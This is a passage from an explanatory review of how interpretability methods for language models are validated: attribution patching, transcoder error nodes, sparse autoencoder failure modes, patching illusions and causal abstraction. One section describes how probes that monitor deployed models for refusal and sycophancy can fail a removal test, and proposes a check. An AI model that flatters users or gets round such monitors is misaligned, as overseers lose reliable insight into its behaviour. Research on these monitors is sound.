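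A residual of zero shows that the attributions add up to the correct total, but many different maps have the same total. Suppose F = x₁ × x₂ and the input moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Along a straight line, each input gets 0.5. If x₁ moves first, then x₂, x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1, and the residual is still zero. Several results use axioms to single out the straight line, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each one fixes the path in advance.

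The choice of baseline matters in the same way. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for image networks. A black pixel then equals its baseline value, so its share is zero even if the network recognises a crow by its black feathers. The residual is zero here and would also be zero for a network with random weights, so it can't detect this problem or replace a null test.

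### What a gradient shortcut missed

Researchers often use activation patching to find which internal components matter for an answer. It makes the same kind of swap as an interchange intervention. For example, they run the model on "City: Barcelona, Country: Spain" with one component's activation taken from a prompt about Beijing and China. The change in the model's loss on "Spain" is that component's effect. Each component needs a separate run, and *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) calculates that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt.

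Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two runs and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (n_second − n_first) · ∂L/∂n

Here n is the component's activation on each prompt and L is the loss. The formula assumes that the loss changes linearly with the activation. Overestimating a component's effect does little harm, because researchers patch the highest-ranked components properly afterwards, but if the formula badly underestimates a component, nobody tests it.

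Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of such misses. One is saturation, which occurs because attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, uses a function that goes flat at its extremes. Suppose an attention weight is σ(10), almost exactly 1, and patching would change it to σ(−2), or 0.12. The slope at 10 is about 0.000045, so the formula predicts a change of about 0.0005, but the real change is 0.88.

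The other cause is cancellation. A component may raise the loss directly by 1.00 and lower it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the formula makes the second part 10% too large, the estimate becomes 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01.

Kramár and colleagues reduce both errors by recomputing the attention weights exactly and by repeating the estimate with the gradients through one layer at a time switched off. Their improved method can still miss components, so they also estimate how large a missed effect could be. They patch random subsets of components together and record the total effect each time. For any one component, let E⁺ be the average effect of the subsets that include it and E⁻ the average of those that don't. The difference D = E⁺ − E⁻ estimates the component's own effect, because the others roughly average out. To test whether the true effect could be as large as some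 threshold θ, they compute

t = (θ − |D|) / s

where s is the standard error of D. A large t rules θ out. The bound is the lowest θ that they can rule out for every component they haven't patched individually. If D is 0.02 and s is 0.01 for the component that is hardest to rule out, the bound at 99% confidence is about 0.02 + 2.33 × 0.01 = 0.043. Four times as many subsets would halve s and, if D stayed the same, lower the bound to 0.032.

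They tried this procedure on Pythia-12B after setting aside the 1,024 highest-ranked components. In one test, the method had missed a component with a sizeable effect, and the procedure found it fairly early. In the other, the method had missed no component with a large effect, and the bound kept falling as the sample grew.

A low bound is reassuring only about single components, because ten thousand components that each have an effect of 0.001 could have a combined effect of 10. The procedure also assumes that a subset's effect is roughly the sum of its members' effects. That assumption fails if two components each suffice to produce the answer. Patching either alone changes nothing, and a small random subset will rarely contain both, so each would have an effect near zero and a low bound, although the model depends on the pair.

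### Error nodes in attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) go beyond ranking components. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Its latents read the activation at one layer and predict the output of the MLP blocks (which process each token separately) at that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, the researchers then draw an attribution graph connecting the prompt's tokens, the active latents and the model's answer.

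The transcoder predicts each MLP block's output imperfectly, so the graph includes error nodes that supply the difference between the real and predicted outputs. With these nodes, the graph reproduces the model's answer exactly on that prompt, however bad the transcoder is, so the match is no evidence for the graph. Without them, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model matched the model's most likely next token on about half of the test prompts, even though its average normalised reconstruction error was only 11.5%. The test excluded easy tokens, on which the model was at least 80% confident.

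The informative number is therefore the share of influence that comes from error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute strength of every link, scale the links into each node so that they sum to 1, and put the results in a matrix A. The sum

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

then gives the influence of each node on each other node along paths of every length. Two scores summarise it, which *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines concisely:

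- **Completeness** takes the share of each node's incoming influence that comes from nodes other than error nodes. It averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the answer.
- **Replacement** is the share of influence from the prompt's tokens to the answer that passes only through nodes other than error nodes.

Suppose every node gets 80% of its input from ordinary nodes and 20% from error nodes. Completeness is 0.80 however long the paths are, but replacement is 0.80ⁿ for a path of n links, so it is 0.64 for two links and 0.33 for five. Path length probably explains much of the gap in replacement scores between two kinds of transcoder. On one prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement, while a set of ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37. Both explain individual steps about equally well, but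 the ordinary ones need more steps. On another prompt, their paths averaged 3.7 links, against 2.3 for the cross-layer transcoder.

When error nodes dominate, the graph can't explain the answer. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder probably predicted the model's activity badly because the prompt was unlike typical text. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes earlier circuits built from SAE latents in which removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model, so error nodes can't be dismissed as noise.

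A transcoder can get a high replacement score by using more active latents, even if its reconstruction is poor. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, a JumpReLU transcoder had the worst reconstruction of the designs tested but the second-best replacement score, because it used 452 active latents per token where others used 360. More active latents provide more paths that bypass the error nodes. At the extreme, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds the graph from all of the model's own neurons. This leaves no error, so the replacement score is 1.0, but a graph of thousands of raw neurons may explain very little to a person. Scores are therefore comparable only between graphs with similar numbers of active latents.

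Readers also rarely see the full graph, so the score that matters is the one for the graph they read. Ameisen and colleagues prune the full graph and can count the removed nodes as errors. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, and the default version with 55 nodes had 0.70.

Some gaps affect neither score. The graph takes the model's attention as given, so it doesn't show why the model attended to particular tokens. When asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answered "B". The graph traced this answer to a latent that fires on the correct option, but it didn't show how the model identified that option, and no error node marked the missing step.

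### Latents that never fire and latents that often fire

A first check of an SAE usually includes measuring how often each latent fires. A dead latent never fires on the test texts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat dead latents as wasted capacity and a sign of trouble in training. In their synthetic benchmark, dead latents seem to explain why Matryoshka SAEs, otherwise the best design, did worse when few latents could be active.

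The number of latents that look dead depends on how much text a researcher samples. A latent for a feature that occurs once in 316,000 tokens has a 73% chance of not firing in a sample of 100,000. A researcher needs about 950,000 tokens for a 95% chance of seeing it fire at least once. A low count of dead latents is also weak evidence of quality, because SAE training often includes an extra term that makes dead latents fire again. That term trains them to reduce the remaining error, which they can do without matching a feature.

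Very frequent latents can come from something in the model's activations, though they too seem suspicious because SAEs are supposed to produce sparse ones. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. To test whether training creates dense latents by accident, they removed the directions of an SAE's dense latents from the activations of Gemma-2-2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned very few dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again.

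Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, so each pair covers both ends of one line. Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph, which is relevant to nearly every prediction. Others affect how confident the model is. Removing one such direction in layer 25 changed the spread of the model's predictions much more than removing randomly chosen ones. Deleting every dense latent as a training fault would throw away this information.

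Even so, dense latents are easy to mislabel. One pair seemed to separate casino facts from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one side or the other and asked a second language model, acting as judge, which side the resulting text resembled. The judge rated 4% of cases unclear with examples from the same text, and 71% with examples from other texts. The pair may mark whichever topic is current, in which case any fixed label would be wrong, but Sun and colleagues can't rule out that it represents something general that people find hard to describe.

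### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

Explained variance treats every part of an activation as equally important, although the model may not. A more direct test replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, lets the model continue, and measures its cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p for the token that really comes next. The usual summary is

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

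where L_zero is the loss after replacing the activation with zeros. A value of 1 means that the reconstruction does no harm on average, and 0 means that it is no better than zeros.

A low value for loss recovered shows that the SAE has lost information the model needs. A high value can overstate the SAE's quality, because replacing activations with zeros raises the loss so much. Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the loss with zeros is 13.0 and the loss with the reconstruction is 3.5. Loss recovered is then 9.5/10, or 95%. But the rise of 0.5 means that the typical probability of the right token has fallen from about 5% to 3%, which makes the model considerably worse. Papers should therefore report the rise in loss as well as the percentage.

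The average can also hide changes in the model's predictions. If the correct token keeps its probability while the other tokens swap theirs, the loss stays the same. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), would detect this because it compares the full set of probabilities before (P) and after (Q).

Reconstructions can score well on explained variance but poorly on loss. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) reports that in the middle layers of some models, explained variance rose with model size at fixed sparsity, while the reconstructions preserved the models' behaviour less well. The source is one person's research log, so the result needs confirmation, but better-known experiments suggest the same thing.

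In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether an SAE's errors are worse than random errors of the same size. He replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random point equally far from the original activation. Both replacements have the same squared error, and so the same explained variance. Yet in the model's main stream of activations, the reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token, so it does not come only from errors building up across a text. For the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7.

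One possible explanation is that the SAE leaves out something the model uses. Another is that a random error in hundreds of dimensions points mostly in directions that real activations rarely take, and changes in those directions may have little effect on the model. An SAE's error lies closer to the directions in which activations vary, so even a harmless-looking omission could do more damage than a random error. A ratio near 1 would not prove that the SAE has the right latents either.

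*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* later reported that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the SAE's error vector and more than 90% of its size. Larger SAEs mostly have high error on the same texts as smaller ones. These patterns let users estimate in advance where an SAE will do badly. They also suggest that enlarging the dictionary won't fix all the errors. The part of the error that no linear function predicts may have different causes, including errors that the SAE itself introduces.

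### How training can prefer the wrong latents

A latent can miss many of its cases even when all the SAE scores so far are perfect, for example through absorption. Suppose a parent feature, "dog", occurs on 20% of tokens, and its child, "golden retriever", occurs on 5%, always together with the parent. Their directions f₁ and f₂ are at right angles, and both features have strength 1.

The true code has one latent for each feature, and both fire on "golden retriever" tokens. The absorbing code has one latent for "dog, but not golden retriever" and another for "dog and golden retriever", so the two never fire on the same token. The second latent points halfway between f₁ and f₂.

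| | True code | Absorbing code |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog" latent fires on | 20% of tokens | 15% of tokens |
| "Golden retriever" latent fires on | 5% of tokens | 5% of tokens |
| Average number of active latents | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Average sparsity penalty | 0.25λ | 0.22λ |
| Share of dogs that the "dog" latent catches | 100% | 75% |

The penalty in the classic training objective is λ times the sum of the activations. On a golden retriever, the true code's activations sum to 1 + 1 = 2. The absorbing code needs a single activation of √2, or 1.41, because that is the length of f₁ + f₂. The averages are therefore

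true code: λ(0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 2) = 0.25λ

absorbing code: λ(0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41) ≈ 0.22λ

Both codes have zero error, so the absorbing one has lower loss for any λ above zero. An ordinary encoder can learn it easily. If the first latent takes the dot product of the activation with f₁ − f₂, its value is 1 for other dogs and exactly 0 for golden retrievers. Capping the number of active latents also favors the absorbing code when the cap is tight. If the cap is an average of 0.20 active latents, the absorbing code still has zero error, but the true code has to drop some of its active latents and no longer reconstructs every activation exactly.

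Explained variance and loss recovered are perfect for both codes, and L0 makes the wrong one look better. To measure absorption, researchers need labels from outside the model. *A is for Absorption* (2024) uses the first letters of words, which anyone can check from the spelling. It uses sparse probing to find the latents for a letter, adding latents as long as each one clearly improves the result, and then looks for words on which those latents fail. Wider and sparser SAEs showed more absorption. Researchers don't have labels this clean for most of the concepts that interest them, such as deception.

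### Hedging and a badly chosen L0

Narrow SAEs have a different problem, which *Feature Hedging* (2025) calls hedging. Suppose an SAE has a single latent for two features, where f₂ occurs only with f₁ and accompanies it 20% of the time. If the latent points along f₁, its squared error is 1 whenever f₂ is also present, or 0.2 on average when f₁ fires. If it writes f₁ + 0.2f₂ instead, the average error drops to 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. Minimizing squared error therefore favors the mixed latent, although it matches neither feature.

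The paper also tested features that are only correlated, so that f₂ sometimes occurs alone. Hedging then appeared with a sparsity penalty of 0.001 and disappeared with 0.1, and an SAE with enough latents learned the true features. Absorption and hedging are hard to fix together because a wider SAE or a heavier penalty can reduce hedging but may increase absorption.

Allowing too few latents to fire has a similar effect even when the dictionary is wide enough. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) created synthetic data with 50 features, 11 of which were active on average. They trained an SAE limited to 5 active latents and compared it with one that had the true feature directions and the same limit. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73 and the correct one had 4.88, so anyone choosing between them by reconstruction at a given L0 would have rejected the correct one.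 In a smaller test, they started an SAE at the correct solution with a limit slightly too low, and training moved it away from that solution.

When features tend to exclude each other, the mixing is negative. A latent for French poetry might contain a little of "not Harry Potter". Such mixtures make latents resemble each other, which suggests a diagnostic that needs no labels:

c = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents

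In the synthetic data, c was lowest at the true L0 of 11. For SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, c rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing worked best near the same point. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that public SAEs very commonly have an L0 below 100, so many of them probably mix features.

The diagnostic c sometimes stays nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so it is better at ruling out L0 values that are far too low than at finding the best one. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely, which no single L0 limit can correct. Using c also requires training a series of SAEs.

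A low c doesn't show that an SAE has learned anything. The frozen random directions that Korznikov and colleagues used as a null test would have a very low c, because random directions in 2,304 dimensions are almost at right angles. A low c also doesn't rule out isolated cases of absorption. The two latents in the absorbing code have a similarity of 0.71, but a dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, so one pair hardly affects the average. Searching for individual pairs with high similarity would find this one, but also pairs like "dog" and "wolf" that may be similar in the model itself.

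### Inputs unlike the training data

Probes have no reconstruction error to monitor. A probe scores any activation it receives, and the score can be close to 1 on text that has nothing in common with its training data. Changes at right angles to the probe's direction w don't affect the score at all. A researcher can check for unfamiliar inputs separately, for instance with the Mahalanobis distance

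d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ is the mean of the training activations and Σ is their covariance. This measures how far x is from the training data, counting a step as larger in directions where the data vary little. If the activations followed a normal distribution in 2,304 dimensions, d² would average 2,304 and rarely stray by more than about 200. Real activations don't follow one, so the researcher should set the alarm level on held-out examples. Estimating Σ also takes more activations than there are dimensions, preferably many more.

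For a sentiment probe trained on English film reviews, a rise in the average d² might mean users have started to submit hotel reviews or reviews in French. The probe may still work on these, so a large distance is a reason to label some new examples and measure the probe's accuracy again. Small distances don't rule out a confounder, because a probe that relies on punctuation, like the latent that seemed to recognise ChatGPT's writing, can fail on new texts that look ordinary.

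## Intervention tests: whether the model uses what the method found

A sentiment probe can pass every null test, see only familiar inputs and still read something that the model ignores. To find out whether the model relies on a direction, researchers change the activation along it while the model is running and watch the output. Let x be the activation and v a direction of length 1. There are three basic operations:

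- **Adding.** x′ = x + αv pushes the activation along v by an amount α that the researcher chooses. This is the steering described earlier.
- **Removing.** x′ = x − (v·x)v sets the activation's value along v to zero and changes nothing at right angles to v.
- **Patching.** x′ = x + (v·s − v·x)v gives the activation the value along v that it has on another input, the source, whose activation is s.

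Adding αv tests whether a change along v is enough to change the behaviour (sufficiency). Patching also tests this, but more strictly, because it uses only values that occur on real inputs, while α can be far larger than any of them. Removing v tests whether the model needs it (necessity). A direction can pass a sufficiency test and fail a necessity test.

Suppose a model classifies a review as positive whenever the first coordinate of its activation is above zero. Positive reviews give (1, 3) and negative ones give (−1, −3). The second coordinate tracks review length, a confounder that the model doesn't use to classify sentiment. A probe trained on these reviews might learn the direction v = (0.2, 0.98), which is mostly length but separates the reviews perfectly. Adding 10v to a negative review's activation gives (1, 6.8), which the model classifies as positive. Replacing the negative review's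 component along v with that of a positive review gives (0.26, 3.15), which is also classified as positive. But removing the component along v from a positive review leaves (0.37, −0.08), and the model still classifies it as positive. Of the four tests (separation, addition, patching and removal), only removal shows that something is wrong with the probe.

### A necessity check for safety probes

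In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which erases a property, such as part of speech, from a language model's activations and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting words. Removing one direction rarely erases a property, so they trained a linear probe, removed its direction, and repeated both steps on what was left until linear probes could no longer find the property.

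A 2026 forum post proposes a removal test for probes that monitor deployed models. It argues that developers usually check only whether a direction detects a behaviour and whether adding it steers the model. The post compares two ways of finding directions for refusal and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. One is logistic regression, and the other is the difference of means, which subtracts the average activation without the behaviour from the average with it.

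| Model and behaviour | Removing the difference of means | Removing the logistic regression direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | Reduces the behaviour | Reduces the behaviour |
| Gemma 2, refusal | Raises it by 3 points | Reduces the behaviour |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | Reduces the behaviour | No clear effect |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | Fails | Fails at 3 of 4 checkpoints |

According to the post, every direction could steer its model and detected the behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91. (Its results also list an AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing, for the difference of means on Mistral, and the post doesn't explain the conflict.)

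The proposed explanation is a confounder such as formality or sentence length. If refused requests tend to be more formal, the difference of means mixes formality with whatever makes the model refuse. Removing it then deletes mostly formality. The check tries to correct for this before it removes anything:

1. Compute the difference of means from labelled activations.
2. Find the direction along which activations vary most within each group, remove it, and compute the difference again. Examples in a group share the same label, so this variation probably comes from something other than the behaviour.
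3. Measure the cosine similarity between the two results. If it is at least 0.80, keep the original direction. Otherwise use the corrected one.
4. Remove the chosen direction at every token and compute a 95% confidence interval for the change in how often the behaviour occurs. The direction passes if the whole interval lies on the expected side of zero. If not, the check raises an alarm.

On Gemma 2 the similarity was 0.54, and removing the corrected direction lowered refusals by 17 points instead of raising them by 3. Whether a drop of that size passes the last step depends on the sample size. If the model refused 60 of 100 prompts before the removal and 43 of a separate 100 after it, the interval for the drop would run from about 3 to 30 points, so it would only just pass.

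Across 22 test cells, the check found a working direction in all 17 cells that had one and raised an alarm in the other 5. The author chose the threshold of 0.80 using the same cells, so this result is weaker evidence than it appears. Any threshold between about 0.55 and 0.92 would have sorted the cells identically, but the author has little confidence that the threshold transfers to other behaviours. The author also takes an alarm to mean that no linear direction at that layer would work, which is too strong a conclusion because the check has tried removing only one.

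### A patch that takes an unused path

Patching can mislead even when the source is an ordinary input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how a patch can change the output through a path that the model doesn't normally use.

In a toy example, an activation has two coordinates. The first tracks the concept, but no later part of the model uses it. The second would change the output if it moved, but it is zero on every real input. The base input gives (−1, 0) and the source gives (1, 0). Patching either coordinate alone has no effect, since the first isn't used and the second is the same on both inputs. A patch along v = (1, 1)/√2 replaces the base's value along v, −0.71, with the source's, 0.71. This adds 1.41v, or (1, 1), to the base activation, giving (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate has moved, so v wrongly appears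 to be how the model represents the concept.

Removing v would not reliably expose this, because it turns the base activation into (−0.5, 0.5), which also moves the second coordinate. Removing both coordinates together is a better test. That gives (0, 0), so the second coordinate stays at 0, as it always is, and the output doesn't change.

Makelov and colleagues found the effect in GPT-2 Small. Their test sentences name two people, such as Mary and John, then name John again as he gives something away, and stop just before the recipient. The model correctly continues with "Mary". Earlier work had traced how attention passes on the position of the repeated name and had found no significant contribution from the MLP block in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues searched that block anyway with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output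 in the desired way. They also used DAS in the residual stream, the activations to which every block adds its output.

The table shows the percentage of the model's preference for the right name that each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model, on average, prefers the wrong name after the patch.

| What they patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
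| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction is the part that the block's output weights turn into zero. These weights map 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later, which leaves DAS plenty to use. After the researchers replaced the block's weights with random ones, DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect. In the residual stream, no direction is disconnected from everything, so the researchers instead used the directions that have no effect on the three main name-copying attention heads.

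The problem extends to editing facts. In GPT-2 XL, a patch along one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared without the disconnected part of that direction. Makelov and colleagues showed that such patches are closely related to a popular method that edits facts by changing an MLP block's weights. This helps explain why edits can succeed in layers that don't seem to store the fact, and it means a successful edit doesn't show where the model stores that fact.

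### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that the next step ignores, so even a good direction will usually have a disconnected part. If so, losing the effect when one removes that part is a result of geometry and doesn't indicate a fault.

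Wu and colleagues' example is a tiny network that Makelov and colleagues had also used. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is x. The third value carries the signal, so (0, 0, 1) should be a sound direction. This direction splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When the input is 1 and the source is 5, patching along the whole direction gives 5, but Wu and colleagues get only 1.8 from the connected part, so the test would reject a direction that everyone accepts.

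This result depends on leaving the connected part shorter than length 1. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling it to make the loss worse, but rescaling removes the loss entirely, and the output is 5 again. The test still can't tell the two directions apart, because the supposedly illusory one, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also gives 5 after rescaling. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden values swaps the roles of the two directions. They maintain that a real model has natural boundaries between attention heads and MLP blocks, which such a rotation would have to cross.

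The two groups also read the GPT-2 result differently. Patching the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues count this as finding nothing, particularly since their own direction in the residual stream reached about 70%. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components contribute to the choice, so a component that removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. That is reasonable, but the MLP result is a weaker example of a convincing false explanation, because few researchers would trust a direction with a success rate of 4.2%. The experiment on facts trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, which Wu and colleagues rightly say invites overfitting.

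### Fitting any algorithm to any network

DAS belongs to a framework called causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher writes down the algorithm, trains a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, and then makes the same interchange interventions in the network and the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. An accuracy of 100% does not necessarily prove that the network runs the algorithm.

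It isn't, if the map can be as complicated as the researcher likes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that such a map exists between any network and any algorithm under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
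- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on the fact that if every input produces a different activation, the activation identifies the input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore compute what the algorithm would do with that input and write an activation that produces the right answer. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the map performs.

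Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can also be learned in practice, even when the last assumption fails. They used the task with two names and an algorithm whose one intermediate variable records whether the names repeat in the same order or the reverse. With a nonlinear map, Pythia models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly, so a null test using the same kind of map on random copies of the network would have revealed the problem. In their largest model (410 million parameters), an eight-layer map gave near-perfect accuracy throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

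Requiring the map to be linear or testing it on new names blocked these fits. The linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress on the task and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. Even the nonlinear map did badly on sentences with names absent from its training data. The theorem guarantees that a map exists for known inputs, but not that anyone can learn one that works on new inputs. Testing on new names is easier to defend, since requiring a linear map assumes that the network represents its variables linearly, which may be false.

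Agreement with an algorithm also does not show where the network stores each variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that locating the variables requires a further condition, which assigns each variable a separate block of the network.

### Linear maps and parasite features

Linear maps are safer, but they can also produce false matches, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features*. They chose a rule that no competent English model should follow: masculine subjects take a singular verb and feminine subjects a plural one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". They trained a map on Pythia-1B that rotates the activation and then linearly transforms just two of its coordinates. Patching through this map made the subject's gender control the number of the verb.

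The model represents gender, and it has a direction that makes plural verbs more likely. The map adds a connection between the two that the model doesn't have. The same thing happens in the patching illusion, but here neither direction has to be disconnected or inactive, and the model may use both for other purposes.

The researchers also tested an explanation that, unlike the gender rule, people had proposed. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might store whether to carry a one from the units to the tens. A purely rotating map had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map found one that could change the model's answer from 91 to 81. Removing the variable's two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12%, give or take 0.13. The model may use these dimensions a little, but it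 can add without them. This doesn't rule out a carry variable, which the model might represent nonlinearly.

The researchers also saw the problem when they moved activations to every part of the two-dimensional space and recorded the output. For the false rules, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output, whereas for ordinary subject-verb agreement in number, the two directions could align.

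*Parasite Features* treats the patching illusion as a special case and so sides mostly with Makelov and colleagues. But it accepts the reply's point that a good direction may have a disconnected part, and bases its own objection on whether the two directions are related in the model. This is obvious for gender and verb number but hard to judge for less familiar variables, and the researchers admit that "causally independent" has no simple definition in a neural network. Both sides can therefore agree on what the patch does to the activation and still disagree about whether it has revealed part of the model's computation, and no accepted test would settle the question.

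### When other components take over

A removal that changes nothing is also ambiguous, because language models can compensate for a missing component. A team led by Thomas McGrath reported this in 2023 and called it the hydra effect. GPT-2 Small, for example, has backup attention heads for the task with two names, which behave somewhat like the main name-copying heads.

Suppose component A adds 3 to the score of the right answer. A later component, B, normally adds nothing, but it adds 2.5 when A is removed. Removing A therefore lowers the score by only 0.5, so A looks unimportant even though it contributed 3 in the normal run. Researchers can detect this by removing A while holding B at its original activation, which lowers the score by the full 3. Removing both components also lowers the score by 3, but it requires knowing which component is the backup.

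This differs from the redundant pairs described earlier, in which both members do the job all the time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that such redundancy is common in large networks and is one source of non-identifiability. In either case, if removing a component has little effect, that shows only that the model can do the task without it, not that it normally does. The necessity check might therefore flag a direction that the model uses. The same caution applies to the small drop in Llama's addition accuracy, as the researchers acknowledge.

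### Directions that predict well but control poorly

Even without a confounder or a backup, the best direction for detecting a concept may be a poor one for controlling it. Suppose the activation is (c + n, n), where c is the concept, equal to 1 or −1, and n is unrelated noise, and the model reads only the first coordinate. The best probe has direction (1, −1)/√2, because subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels the noise and leaves exactly c. But removing that direction leaves (c/2 + n, c/2 + n), so half of the concept is still in the coordinate that the model reads. The difference of means points along (1, 0). This direction is a worse detector because of the noise, but removing it deletes the concept completely.

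Something like this could explain the sycophancy result for Llama 3, where removing the difference-of-means direction worked but removing the logistic regression direction did not. The reverse was true for Gemma 2, so developers can't choose one method and skip the removal test.

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, compared how well several interpretability methods control what a model writes. They tested SAEs, probes, the logit lens and the tuned lens (a version of the logit lens with an extra trained transformation) on four models from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3 8B. The 210 prompts, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?", were open-ended so that a model could bring in almost any topic. For each method, the researchers strengthened a feature and checked whether its topic appeared in the text and whether the text still made sense.

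All the methods could change the output, but not consistently across features and models. The two lenses did better than SAEs and probes on simple topics. The researchers suspect that probes had learned spurious correlations and that many SAE latents had wrong labels. The comparison probably favours the lenses, since their features are tokens and the test rewards writing about a particular word. The methods also often made the text less coherent, and overall they did worse than asking for the topic in the prompt.

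A method can do poorly on such a test without having misread the model, because the researcher may have pushed the activation too far, or the model may use the feature for something other than writing about it. Lee and colleagues also note that an intervention can affect several behaviours at once, work on one input but not on a similar one, or have the same effect as an intervention on a different feature. In one of their examples, an SAE latent for refusal, found on chat conversations, did not generalise to ordinary web text. Researchers therefore need to test an intervention on the kinds of input where people will rely on it, and record what else it changes.

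## Agreement between training runs and between methods

When researchers can't check a result directly, they often try to reproduce it by repeating the training with the same method or by using a different method. A matching result supports the original only to the extent that the two attempts could not have gone wrong in the same way.

### What a second positive result adds

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a model represents sentiment at a certain layer. Two methods are available. Each gives a positive result 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. By Bayes' rule, one positive result raises the probability to

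0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

If the methods err independently, two positive results raise it to

0.3 × 0.8² / (0.3 × 0.8² + 0.7 × 0.2²) = 0.192 / 0.220 ≈ 0.87

If the two methods always make the same errors, the second is positive whenever the first is, so the probability stays at 0.63, even after ten such methods. Most real cases lie between this and fully independent errors. If the second method copies the first method's result half the time and otherwise errs independently, two positives give 0.72. One positive and one negative result return the probability to 0.30.

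Nobody knows these error rates for a real method, or how far two methods' errors overlap. Researchers can only look for reasons why the errors might coincide, and there are several common ones:

- **The same dataset.** In the data where machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop, a probe, an SAE latent and an attribution map could all have picked up the punctuation.
- **The same linear assumption.** Linear probes, SAEs and distributed alignment search all look for directions, so all of them may misdescribe something that the model represents along a curve.
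- **The same labelling model.** If one language model labels the latents of two SAEs and tends to ignore context, both sets of labels will ignore context.
- **The same training objective.** In the "golden retriever" example, the absorbing code had a lower loss than the true one, so an SAE trained again from scratch would tend to make the same mistake.

### Sparse autoencoders that differ only in their seed

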